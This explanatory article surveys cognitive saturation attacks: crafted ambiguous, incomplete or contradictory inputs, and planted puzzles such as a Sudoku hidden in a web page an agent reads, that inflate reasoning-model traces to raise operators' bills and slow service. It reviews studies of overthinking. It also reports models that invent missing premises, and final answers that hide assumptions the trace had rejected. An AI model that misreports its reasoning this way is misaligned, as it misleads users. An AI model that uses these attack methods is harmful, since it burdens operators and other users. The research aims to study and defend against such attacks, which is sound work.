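# Cognitive saturation attacks: ambiguous and conflicting inputs that exhaust an AI system's reasoning

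## What is a cognitive saturation attack?

A cognitive saturation attack, or saturation attack for short, is an input written to make a reasoning model do far more reasoning than the request requires. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Producing the trace takes computing time, which someone has to pay for whether or not the trace is useful. An attacker who makes the model do twenty times the usual work can therefore run up a bill or slow down a service, even if the answer is correct and the software has no security flaw.

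The term is not a standard one. Researchers have published most of the evidence as work on overthinking, slowdown or denial of service.

### How a trace grows

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The serving software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. A reasoning model repeats this loop many times to produce the trace, then continues with the answer, so the two form one continuous sequence.

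The loop normally stops when the model produces an end marker. Nothing in the prompt fixes when that will happen, because each new token depends on everything before it, including the tokens the model has only just written. A sentence that casts doubt on an earlier step makes another round of checking likely, and that round may turn up a fresh doubt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, write the length of what comes out as

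generated tokens = min(cap, context window − input tokens, natural stopping length)

The operator of the service sets the cap, and the context window is the most text the model can hold at once. An attacker tries to change the length at which the model stops on its own, which is partly predictable. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the length of a trace from the model's internal state just after it had read the prompt. The estimates correlated with the real lengths at 0.75 on the model the network was trained for and at 0.56 on other models. That is good enough to rank a large batch of prompts, but rather weak for estimating the trace length of any single prompt.

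Delay, memory use and cost all rise with the length of the trace. The model has to finish one token before it can start the next, so twice the tokens take roughly twice the time or more. To avoid recomputing everything at each step, serving software stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache. The cache grows with the trace and takes up memory that other users' requests also need. The model has to read the whole cache to generate each new token, so late tokens take longer than early ones. If a step takes a fixed time *a*, plus a time *b* for each token already in the cache, then a trace of *n* tokens after a short prompt takes about *an* + *bn*²/2. The second term is the quadratic term that Liu and colleagues give for long traces. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), puts less weight on that term and attributes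 the attacker's leverage over a text generator mainly to the number of steps.

### Counting tokens and money

Companies that sell access by the token generally charge more for a token produced than for a token sent, and they bill the trace as output even where they hide it from the customer. The price of a request is

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

A hypothetical service charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A normal question of 100 tokens leads to 1,000 tokens of output, including the reasoning trace, while a hostile question of the same length leads to 20,000.

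| | Normal question | Hostile question |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 100 | 100 |
| Output tokens | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost of input | $0.0004 | $0.0004 |
| Cost of output | $0.02 | $0.40 |
| Total | about $0.02 | about $0.40 |

One such request costs only forty cents, but ten thousand cost about $4,000, compared with about $200 for normal requests. Prices also vary widely between models. The updated version of *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-5.5 Pro at $270 per million output tokens, so the hostile question would cost $5.40 on that model.

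Who pays for the extra work depends on the contract. Chatbot subscribers pay a flat fee, so the provider absorbs the cost, and Liu and colleagues base their attack on that asymmetry. Kumar and colleagues study applications that run on someone else's model and are free or flat-priced for users, so the application's operator gets the bill. An attack meant to run up the bill rather than stop the service is called denial of wallet, though the same hostile input can do both.

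Two ratios describe how bad an input is. The length ratio divides the tokens produced for the hostile input by the tokens produced for a comparable normal one, which gives 20 in the invented case. The amplification ratio divides the tokens produced by the tokens sent, which gives 200. Papers do not always distinguish the two ratios, which can differ widely. The prompts of *ReasoningBomb* reached an average amplification ratio of 286.7 but drew only six to seven times as many tokens as benign queries did. Gu and colleagues, whose "amplification factor" corresponds to the length ratio, rightly refuse to count 286.7 as an amplification factor, because an input can have a high amplification ratio without being an attack. The normal question in the table already has an amplification ratio of 10, and a ten-token sum that draws 300 tokens of needless reasoning has a ratio of 30.

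Liu and colleagues conclude that the best attack is the shortest prompt that reliably triggers near-maximal output, because it has the highest amplification ratio of tokens generated to tokens sent. If output is capped at 32,000 tokens, for example, a 100-token prompt that reaches the cap has a ratio of 320, while a 1,000-token prompt that reaches it has a ratio of 32. The shorter prompt makes the model do more work for each token the attacker sends, but it doesn't do more damage per request. Both prompts make the model generate 32,000 tokens, and the longer one takes slightly more computation to process.

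A weakness of the length ratio is that it depends on which input is chosen as the "comparable normal" one. Gu and colleagues recommend using a set of benign inputs that match the hostile one in task, model, settings and hardware, and taking the median of that set as the denominator. They report that published studies often break such rules. They add that when an attack drives a model to its length cap, the ratio is largely the cap divided by the normal length, so raising the cap makes the same attack look stronger.

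### From sponge examples to reasoning models

The idea is older than reasoning models. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) observed that a neural network can use very different amounts of energy and time on two inputs of equal size. They called the inputs that use the most "sponge examples" and gave two causes for the difference. The first is that some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that leaves few zeros inside the network takes more energy to process. The second, which matters far more for language, is that a translation model, like a chatbot, loops until it produces an end-of-sentence token, so an input that delays this token makes the loop run more times. Odd spelling also adds work, because the software that splits text into tokens uses fewer tokens for familiar words. The word "Athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens, but seven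 with one typing error.

The group used a genetic algorithm to find sponge examples. The algorithm starts with random inputs and measures the energy use or delay each one causes. The tenth with the highest measurements become parents. The algorithm splices them together and makes random changes to produce the next generation, then repeats the cycle. An attacker who can only send inputs and time the responses can run this search. The resulting inputs often raised language models' energy use and delay about thirtyfold. Image classifiers do nearly the same amount of work for every picture, so their energy use rose by only 1 to 3 percent.

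In the best-known result, Shumailov and colleagues used 50-character inputs to raise the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The factor of 6,000 that people quote is the ratio of the two response times, and it reflects the very small baseline as much as the long delay. The group also suspected that Azure cached earlier inputs, which would make any timing of the service hard to interpret.

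Reasoning models changed the attack in several ways, one of which is that they can produce much longer outputs. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier study of translation models, *NMTSloth*, which found that 1,370 of 1,455 public models limited their output to between 500 and 600 tokens. Liu and colleagues provoked reasoning traces that averaged 19,263 tokens. Operators cannot simply go back to the old limits, because developers train these models to write more on harder problems, where a correct answer often depends on the extra length.

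Attacks on reasoning can also be harder to notice than earlier attacks. When a fifty-character sentence produces pages of translation, the user can see that something is wrong, but a reasoning trace is often invisible to the user. Kumar and colleagues designed their attack around this. They count an attack as successful only if the trace gets much longer while the visible answer stays close to what it would have been. The hostile input can also look ordinary. Sponge examples for text were mostly strings that no person would type, but the length of a reasoning trace depends on the content of the question. A fluent, grammatical question can therefore produce a long trace, and a filter that looks for gibberish will let it through.

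The amount of computation already varied with the input in systems for translation and object detection, and in networks that stop early on easy cases, so reasoning models are not a wholly new kind of target. Gu and colleagues treat them as enlarging that older weakness.

### Names and neighbours

Shumailov and colleagues used the term "energy-latency attacks", and other names have followed. Kumar and colleagues use "slowdown attacks". *CODE* (2026), a paper on systems that look up documents before they answer, uses "overthinking attack" for attempts to lengthen the reasoning rather than alter the output. Liu and colleagues use "prompt-induced inference-time denial of service", while *Inducing Overthink* (2026) uses "DoS (denial of service) attack". Gu and colleagues use "latency attack" for the whole family, including attacks on cameras and self-driving cars. The security company Bitsight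 uses "token torching" in a blog post, *Token Torching*, and lists methods that include hiding conflicting facts or instructions in text that an AI system will read. The trade press then adopted the phrase, for example in IT Brew's *Meet the newest AI security threat*.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, say that inconsistent terminology has fragmented the field, and they propose a division by behaviour. In "overthinking", the model stays on the task and would stop by itself, but writes much more than is useful. In "unbounded drift", it gets stuck in a loop and may not stop until it hits a limit. The division is useful, though some cases begin as one and turn into the other. Saturation attacks deliberately provoke overthinking in a wider sense, meaning reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer, but this can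 also happen without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues cite long, repetitive reasoning traces for the sum of 2 and 3.

A cognitive saturation attack can overload a system with few requests, each well formed and of normal size, because the excess work arises inside the model. An ordinary denial-of-service flood instead uses thousands of machines to send more requests than a server can handle. As Gu and colleagues point out, the closest parallels in classical computing are inputs that force a normally fast algorithm onto its slowest path, such as a short text that makes a pattern-matching routine run for minutes. Limits on requests per minute catch floods but do little against saturation attacks, as Shumailov and colleagues had already noted about sponge examples. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues that capped responses at 32,000 tokens, hostile requests made up 10 percent of traffic but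 used 64.3 percent of the computing time, and ordinary users' throughput fell by roughly half.

Theft of access can also run up a victim's bill, but it differs from a saturation attack. The thief uses a stolen key for ordinary work, whereas the attacker in *ReasoningBomb* is a paying subscriber who stays within the rate limits. "Cognitive overload" jailbreaks are different too, because they aim to get answers that the developers have forbidden. Kumar and colleagues note that harmful output can trigger a system's defences against jailbreaks, but a saturation attack need not produce any.

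### Four kinds of costly input

Some questions are costly because they have no proper answer, and logic gives an exact way to say so. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, take a set of premises *P* and a question *Q* and collect every answer that the premises entail:

F(P, Q) = { A : P ⊢ A, and A resolves Q }

The sign ⊢ means "entails". A question is well posed when this set has exactly one member, and ill-posed when it has none or several. For example, "A school buys 6 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 24. How many pencils does it buy?" is well posed because the set's only member is 144.

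Without the sentence about the 24 pencils, the question has a missing premise. Fan and colleagues define this case as one where removing a premise means that the set of answers that follow from the premises no longer has exactly one member. In classical logic, the set must then be empty, because removing premises never allows new conclusions. In this example, no number of pencils follows from "6 boxes". A person sees this at once, but the reasoning models that Fan and colleagues tested mostly wrote two to four times as much for such questions as for intact ones.

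Putting the sentence back and adding "Each box holds 20" makes the premises contradict each other. Now too many answers follow instead of too few, because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. The premises give "a box holds 24" and, since 20 is not 24, "a box does not hold 24". The first implies the weaker statement "a box holds 24, or the school buys 7 pencils". But a box does not hold 24, so the school buys 7 pencils. The same two steps give 8, or a million. In practice, people look for the mistake, pick the more plausible figure or ask. The formal result only explains why more deduction cannot settle the question, because the premises support every answer equally well.

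Ambiguous questions, by contrast, can be read in more than one way. One example is "Two teachers ordered 6 boxes of 24 pencils. How many pencils did they order?" The answer is 144 if the teachers placed one order together and 288 if each of them ordered 6 boxes. Each reading gives its own set of premises and makes the question well posed. The definition assumes the premises are already settled, but the wording of this question doesn't determine which set is meant.

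The definition is also stricter than everyday talk, where people rarely state all their premises. "How many days are there in 6 weeks?" has an answer only because everybody knows how long a week is. *P* therefore has to include the common knowledge the two sides share, and where that knowledge ends is a matter of judgement. A borderline question may be clear to the person who typed it. This is one reason why honest users often ask ill-posed questions, and why an operator cannot treat every such question as hostile.

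A model can respond to all three faults briefly and correctly. It can abstain, either by saying that the question cannot be answered as it stands or by asking for what is missing. If the question is ambiguous, it can also answer both readings in two lines.

The fourth kind of input is a well-posed problem that takes a great many steps. Nothing is wrong with the problem, so the model has no such reason to stop early. Kumar and colleagues measured how many reasoning tokens three models from 2024 and early 2025 used on various problems: OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, and DeepSeek-R1. Problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which defeat most people, took 8,923 tokens on average, while simple Sudoku puzzles took 21,080. How hard a problem is for people is evidently a poor guide to how many tokens a model will use, probably because a Sudoku requires many easy placements that the solver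 often has to undo. Using 21,080 tokens is reasonable when a user asks for the solution to a Sudoku, but the same puzzle becomes a saturation attack when somebody plants it in a web page that a model consults to answer a question about the weather.

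## Why do unanswerable questions make models think longer?

Reasoning models often write more when a question is missing a fact than when it is complete. Fan and colleagues showed this in April 2025 by deleting one necessary fact from each of several hundred grade-school math problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 3,246 tokens for the incomplete problems and 1,226 for the complete ones, and it abstained in only 16.5 percent of cases. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, wrote 202 tokens for the incomplete problems and 212 for the complete ones, and it abstained in 46.9 percent of cases.

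Fan and colleagues were studying reasoning quality rather than security, but attackers can also use the effect. *Inducing Overthink*, which describes an automated search for inputs that prolong reasoning, cites the effect among the known forms of overthinking.

### Building questions without answers

The study used 990 questions in four sets. A program generated the formula set, which has 50 expressions such as ln(*a* + *b*), each containing at least one letter without a value. Another set was based on SVAMP, a collection of elementary-school word problems. The researchers shuffled the stories and questions and kept 300 mismatched pairs, so a story about cookies might end with a question about pencils.

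The largest set has 582 questions from GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems that take several steps to solve. The researchers picked problems with two or three numerical conditions, deleted one condition at random and threw out any problem that human checkers could still solve. The last 58 questions come from the competition problems in MATH 500. The researchers chose suitable problems by hand and removed one premise from each. Only the GSM8K and MATH questions have intact counterparts, so a length ratio can't be calculated for the other sets.

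Seven reasoning models and five conventional ones answered the questions. The reported lengths include the trace and the final answer. GPT-4o measured abstention by reading the last two paragraphs of each response and judging whether the model had said that information was missing.

For the formula and SVAMP sets, the judge was instructed to count a formula with variables as an answer. A model that replied that ln(*a* + *b*) cannot be worked out further without values could therefore be marked as failing to abstain, even though that is a good reply. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks a reply that leaves the unknown as a variable above a plain refusal. The abstention rates on formulas probably understate how often models responded sensibly.

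### The size of the effect

All seven reasoning models wrote more for the incomplete GSM8K problems than for the intact ones, while all five conventional models wrote less. These are the results for six of the twelve models:

| Model | Tokens, incomplete | Tokens, intact | Length ratio | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,246 | 1,226 | 2.6 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2,302 | 519 | 4.4 | 24.6% |
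| OpenAI o3-mini | 1,516 | 384 | 3.9 | 23.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 838 | 348 | 2.4 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 202 | 212 | 1.0 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 219 | 246 | 0.9 | 44.0% |

OpenAI's o1 wrote more than twice as much when a premise was missing, but it also abstained more often than any of the conventional models. Long reasoning and poor abstention are therefore separate problems, though most of the models had both.

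The type of missing premise also mattered. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 84.3 percent of the mismatched SVAMP problems, though it used 1,996 tokens on average, about sixteen times as many as GPT-4o. On the competition problems, its abstention rate fell to 3.8 percent and its average length rose to 7,268 tokens, compared with 3,200 for the intact versions. Some of that reasoning was justified, because discovering that a competition problem lacks a premise can take real mathematics. The formulas require no such mathematics, yet DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4,757 tokens on them and its distilled relative averaged 12,911.

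There are two reasons to be cautious about the study's results. The published table gives s1.1-32B and QwQ-32B, two other open reasoning models, exactly the same average lengths on intact problems in both paired sets, which looks like a copying error. The group also ran the open models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and can trap a model in a repeating loop, so some of the very long averages may be partly due to this setting.

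Leaving a premise out of a question is a fairly weak attack. At $20 per million output tokens, the extra 2,020 tokens that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a GSM8K problem would cost about four cents. But an attacker needs no skill or special access to write questions with missing premises.

### Doubt without a decision

When asked "What is the value of a?" with no other information, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for several minutes, wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. Fan and colleagues print more of its reasoning trace for a GSM8K problem in which Kyle buys last year's best-selling book for $19.50. The model has to find the original price without being told the discount.

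DeepSeek-R1 first suggested that the book might have been on sale. In the next paragraph it wrote that the problem gave no discount percentage, which it would need to calculate the price. It considered sales tax, then wrote that the problem might be incomplete and that the original price was impossible to determine. It could reasonably have stopped there, but the next paragraph opened with "But maybe" and suggested a discount of 25 percent. The model then pointed out that the problem did not specify this, reread the question, called the unknown price *P* and found again that it could not write an equation. Dozens of paragraphs later, after discussing the tax rules of other countries, it settled on $26 as the "most plausible" answer.

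In its final answer, the model called 25 percent a common assumption and solved 0.75*P* = 19.50. A user who saw only that short answer would not know that the model had repeatedly rejected the assumption in its trace. GPT-4o, given the same problem, wrote down the general formula for a discount and asked for the rate.

To find out how common early doubt was, Fan and colleagues split each trace into steps at the blank lines and had GPT-4o find the first step that suggested the answer might depend on an unstated condition. On the GSM8K problems, 95.5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's traces contained such a step. It came at step 2 on average, in traces that averaged 54 steps. The rates for three other open reasoning models ranged from 83.3 to 100 percent. On the formulas, all four models expressed doubt every time. The models still usually gave an answer after expressing doubt.

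Word counts suggest that the remaining steps consisted more of new guesses than of checks on old ones. "Alternatively" appeared 1.7 times in DeepSeek-R1's average response to an intact problem and 16.9 times in its average response to an incomplete one. "Wait" rose from 3.5 to 14.4. Longer texts contain more of every word, so rates are more informative than counts. Per thousand tokens, "alternatively" rose from 1.4 to 5.2, and "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" together rose from 3.5 to 13.8, while "check" fell from 2.0 to 1.2.

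Fan and colleagues also measured how similar the steps in s1.1-32B's traces were to one another, by converting each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average similarity was 0.50 for incomplete problems and 0.45 for intact ones, where 1 would mean an exact match. This is weaker evidence of repetition than the traces themselves, because the difference is small and the calculation covered only responses of more than 50 steps. s1.1-32B averaged 29 steps on intact problems, so the intact responses in the comparison were unusually long.

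The claim that models almost always notice the flaw depends on what counts as noticing. Fan and colleagues accepted a single doubtful paragraph, and a trace of 54 steps has many chances to contain one. They give no rate for intact problems, where a model may also wonder briefly whether it has all the facts. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, set a higher bar and asked whether the trace explicitly recognised that information was missing. They tested two open reasoning models on the questions of Fan and colleagues and on four other sets, including one of medical diagnosis:

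| Model | Recognised the gap | Abstained | Abstained after recognising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |

By this measure, the Qwen model did not clearly recognise the gap in 47.1 percent of cases, and in another 31.8 percent it recognised the gap but answered anyway. Fan and colleagues conclude that models can tell that a question is unsolvable but do not "dare" to abstain. That describes the second failure well but leaves out the more common one, failing to recognise the gap.

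Gu, Li and colleagues also found that when the prompt told the models to verify first that they had all the necessary information, the models abstained in more than 90 percent of the cases where they recognised that some was missing. Average length on the insufficient questions fell from 2,606 to 715 tokens for the DeepSeek model and from 2,839 to 960 for the Qwen model. The prompt also asked for as few tokens as possible when a question was answerable, so it may have encouraged brevity in general. Even so, the models were clearly able to stop after recognising that information was missing, though they usually did not without the instruction.

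Small models follow a similar course. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Pause or Fabricate?* that such models often write that they "need to know" something in the first half of a response, then soon write "let us assume" and invent it. In their preliminary tests, more than 47.7 percent of the tokens came after the first sign of uncertainty. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one of the models with no special training in reasoning, identified only 4.6 percent of incomplete GSM8K problems. Conventional models can therefore also invent premises, although the larger ones that Fan and colleagues tested did so more briefly.

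### What newer studies found

The original study tested models from 2024 and early 2025. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) reported a much smaller effect. Four open reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones, a ratio of 1.2. The prompt had warned the models that information might be missing and told them to stop as soon as possible if it was. In a wider comparison of seven models, the researchers estimated an 85 percent probability that unanswerable questions drew longer traces, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

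When the models reasoned about missing information, they typically identified it within the first quarter of the trace. Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed responses from 83 human participants, who had seen examples of both kinds of question beforehand. Unlike the models, the participants took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones, and on mathematics they were, if anything, slightly faster when the question had no answer.

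The fall from 2.6 to 1.2 is not good evidence of progress, because the tests differ too much. The averages of Gu, Li and colleagues help separate the effect of the model from that of the test. Without the added instruction, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which is about as old as the models in the original study, wrote 2,606 tokens for insufficient questions and 1,687 for well-defined ones. That ratio of 1.5 is far below the 4.4 that Fan and colleagues found for a larger version of the model, so much of the apparent improvement probably comes from the change of questions. The newer Qwen3 model had a ratio of 1.1 on the same test, but only because it wrote more for the well-defined questions (2,659 tokens). It wrote 2,839 for the insufficient ones, which is also more than the older model wrote.

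Models still abstained too rarely in these tests. Gu, Li and colleagues report abstention rates of 18.6 to 41.4 percent for a group of open and closed models that solved most well-defined questions correctly. None of the newer length figures comes from a large commercial model, so those models may behave differently.

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but examines their explanations rather than the length of their traces. The models had to decide whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. In some cases, the researchers left out a fact needed for the proof. At a proof depth of 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 such statements, but only 34 of its explanations named the missing fact. Another 21 attributed the failed proof to facts that the model could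 have proved. OpenAI shows only a summary of the trace, and 14 responses gave no reasoning, so the full traces may have been somewhat better.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake to DeepSeek-R1. It correctly rejected 91 unprovable statements, but it also rejected 97 of the 100 provable ones, claiming that conditions were missing when they were in the text. Only 11 percent of its correct rejections identified the fact that was missing. A high abstention rate therefore means little without a matching set of answerable questions, because a model that reports missing information whenever a proof gets long will pass a test made up only of unanswerable ones.

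### Possible causes

Fan and colleagues suspect that the cause is how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the results, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. If every training problem has an answer and the score depends only on getting it right, abstaining always scores zero, while a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average. More reasoning may raise *p* and isn't penalized, so this training doesn't teach a model that it should sometimes give up.

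A length penalty changes the calculation. In its simplest form, with a small constant λ, the score becomes

reward = accuracy − λ × tokens

Tsvilodub and colleagues set λ at 0.0001 for their smaller models and applied it only beyond the first 200 tokens. At that rate, another 1,000 tokens add 0.1 to the penalty, so they are worth generating only if they raise the chance of a correct result by more than ten percentage points.

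The claim that such training discourages abstention now has good experimental support. Tong and colleagues trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on answerable problems only, rewarding correct answers. They then scored the models on 274 incomplete problems, giving the most credit for asking for the missing fact and less for a conditional answer or a refusal. The score of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 22.81 to 8.66, and that of the 14-billion-parameter model from 29.20 to 5.29. Meanwhile, the smaller model's accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems rose from 83.7 to 93.9 percent. However, these scores measure only the models' final responses, not how long they reason.

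The role of the missing length penalty is less certain. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models further on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. When they rewarded only correct behaviour, including correct abstention, the models abstained more often but still wrote an average of 1,170 tokens on unanswerable questions, compared with 1,261 before. With a length penalty added, the average fell to 243, slightly below the 275 for answerable questions. Models evidently learn to stop early from a length penalty rather than from learning when to abstain. But this does not show that the excess arose because the original training lacked such a penalty. Testing that would require training the same model twice on ordinary problems, with and without the penalty, and comparing its traces on ill-posed ones.

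Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the excess length to reasoning training, because conventional versions of the same models showed no clear difference in length between the two kinds of question. But their estimate of that difference ranges from about 760 tokens in one direction to 710 in the other, so the conventional models could easily have a gap as large as the 206 tokens found in the reasoning models. They have much stronger evidence that reasoning training makes models worse at abstaining.

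Distillation, in which developers train one model on text written by another, can also spread the habit. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conventional model, on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the unsolvable formulas. Afterwards it wrote more for all GSM8K problems and abstained less. It also wrote more for incomplete problems than for intact ones, which it had not done before. A small model can therefore pick up the behaviour from very few examples. The experiment does not show which part of the examples was responsible, because the group reports no comparison model trained on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to solvable questions. Distillation also cannot explain how DeepSeek-R1 itself acquired the habit.

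Unfamiliarity may also explain the longer reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that the length of a reasoning trace often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data, rather than how much computation it needs. If developers train models mainly on problems with answers, a problem without one will be unfamiliar. This would fit the results, but it remains a conjecture because none of the experiments on missing premises varied familiarity separately.

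In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that a model forms a quick guess when it reads a question, before it writes any reasoning, and keeps rechecking when its reasoning leads to a different answer. They call this guess an "internal bias". To estimate it, they had models answer each question 64 times without writing any reasoning, then compared those answers with the one the model reached after reasoning. They split the questions into two halves by how much these answers disagreed. In the main results, reasoning traces were 21 to 43 percent longer in the half with more disagreement. In a closer analysis, the models reached a first answer after about the same number of tokens whatever the disagreement, so the extra length came after that answer and did not simply reflect harder questions.

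Two interventions on a 14-billion-parameter model support a causal link. In the first, the researchers deleted the question from the model's input as soon as the trace reached a first answer. The reasoning after that point shrank by 31 to 53 percent, while accuracy stayed about the same on simple tasks and rose on harder ones. In the second, they trained the model further to plant guesses about how many times a character occurs in a word. Traces were 455 tokens long when false guesses were planted where the model's own had been good, compared with 356 for a control group trained on unrelated false statements. True guesses planted where the model's own had been poor led to traces of 412 tokens, compared with 601 for a control group trained on unrelated true statements.

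All of these tasks had definite answers, so extending the explanation to ill-posed questions is conjecture, though an attractive one. In the Kyle trace, the model keeps returning to the wording of the question, and Dang and colleagues found that attention to the question, meaning the weight the model gives to those words, rises more than fourfold when a model starts to recheck. Perhaps the wording of a school problem implies so strongly that a number exists that the model checks again each time it finds otherwise. But their measure of disagreement compares the first guess with a reasoned answer, and an ill-posed question may never yield one. Researchers could test the conjecture directly by deleting the question as soon as the model first writes that information is missing. If the conjecture is right, the model should then stop sooner.

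## Do contradictory instructions have the same effect?

Contradictions often make a model's answers worse, but there is much less evidence that they make it reason for longer. These effects can occur separately, since a model can follow the wrong instruction after 100 tokens or find the right answer after 20,000, and only the second costs more. The security industry already describes "contradiction injection" as a way to raise costs, which assumes that conflicting text lengthens the reasoning trace.

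A problem can contain contradictory facts, such as 24 pencils per box in one sentence and 20 in another. Instructions can also conflict. For example, a company may use the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any conversation, to tell a model to answer only in English, and a user may then ask for French. Contradictory facts leave a question without a single right answer, but conflicting instructions usually have one, because developers want models to prioritize the system prompt over the user, and the user over a document or tool output.

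A model can answer a question with a contradiction more easily than one with a missing premise. If a question omits the number of pencils in a box, the model has to invent a number or abstain, whereas if it gives two conflicting numbers, the model can pick one, multiply and finish in the usual time. A longer reasoning trace seems likely only if the model detects the conflict and attempts to resolve it.

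### Misleading information

*Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) provides the most direct measurement of response length. It added helpful, irrelevant or misleading information to questions. With reasoning switched on, responses were shortest with helpful information and much longer with misleading information than with either of the other two kinds. Extra text alone does not explain the difference, because irrelevant information also lengthens the prompt. The longer responses were not necessarily more accurate.

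The paper suggests that the model may write more because it is trying to reconcile conflicting cues. The results fit that explanation, but misleading information may conflict only with what the model already knows or works out, not with anything in the question. The lengths also cover whole responses, so they do not show how much of the increase was in the reasoning trace.

### Reconciling two statements

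In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) asked 13 models to explain how two seemingly contradictory statements could both be true. For example, if Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day, she may be buying it for her colleagues. The pairs of statements came from a collection in which 100 people had judged each pair. The researchers took the 275 pairs that people most often called contradictory, then kept the 195 that Google's Gemma-4-31B, acting as a judge, also called contradictory.

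Each model had to write a one-sentence explanation. It succeeded if the judge found that the second statement followed from the first statement and the explanation together, and that the explanation did not contradict the first statement. All 13 models can answer with or without reasoning, and the researchers tested both modes. These are the results for six of them, with token counts for the reasoning mode that include the final sentence:

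| Model | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning | Tokens, successful | Tokens, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 11.3% | 16.4% | 6,212 | 6,470 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.6% | 51.3% | 5,325 | 5,409 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.1% | 54.4% | 4,906 | 5,543 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 45.6% | 47.2% | 1,043 | 1,586 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.4% | 62.1% | 178 | 182 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.1% | 62.6% | 118 | 122 |

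Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models used around 60 times as many reasoning tokens on average as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. For total output, the ratio is about 40, based on the table's full figures. It is lower because the final sentence makes up a large part of GPT-5.6's short responses. Despite using fewer reasoning tokens, all three GPT-5.6 models succeeded more often than the best Qwen model.

The sixty-fold gap is between model families. It does not show how much length a contradiction adds, because the study included no consistent pairs for comparison. The Qwen models may write thousands of tokens about any two sentences, as an older Qwen model did about well-defined questions in the tests by Gu, Li and colleagues. Part of the gap may also come from settings, because the GPT-5.6 models ran at medium reasoning effort.

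The models were also told that the two statements appeared to contradict each other and were asked for a way to reconcile them. In ordinary work, a model gets no such warning about a contradiction and may never look for an explanation.

### Longer reasoning and failure

All 13 models wrote more on average when they failed than when they succeeded. To allow for differences between models and pairs, Chan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression of this form:

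log(odds of success) = *m* + *b* × log₂(output tokens) + *c* × *w*

Here *m* is a constant for each model and *w* is the share of people who called the pair contradictory. The estimate for *b* means that each doubling of output goes with 44 percent lower odds of success. If a response has a 50 percent chance of success, one twice as long has about a 36 percent chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 32 to 55 percent lower odds, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

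This does not show that longer reasoning causes failure, because a pair that is hard to reconcile can lead both to a longer trace and to a worse explanation. The regression uses *w* to control for difficulty, and a rise of ten percentage points in *w* went with 12.6 percent lower odds of success. But *w* measures how people read the two sentences, which is only a rough guide to how hard the pair is for a particular model.

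Failure can also make the trace longer, because a model that hasn't found a good explanation keeps searching when it could otherwise have stopped early, and it may eventually settle for a bad one. In that case, cutting the trace short would save tokens without improving the explanation.

All 13 models succeeded more often with reasoning than without it, and Qwen3.5-4B's success rate rose from 13.3 to 40.5 percent. This is also evidence against reasoning itself being the cause of the failures. Overthinking could still be a cause, since some reasoning can help even if too much does harm. To test this, researchers would have to cut short or extend the reasoning traces for the same pairs and compare the resulting explanations.

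The judge also adds some uncertainty. Two of the researchers rated 104 explanations and agreed on 76 percent of them. Where they agreed, the judge gave the same verdict 82 percent of the time.

### Overlooked contradictions

A model spends effort reconciling a conflict only if it detects one. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested this in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* with chains of rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C". In the contradiction test, the model receives five rules leading from A to F, along with the statements that A is true and C is false, and must decide whether F is true. C follows from A and the first two rules, so the model has to derive C before the conflict appears. The benchmark counts "Indeterminate" as the correct answer.

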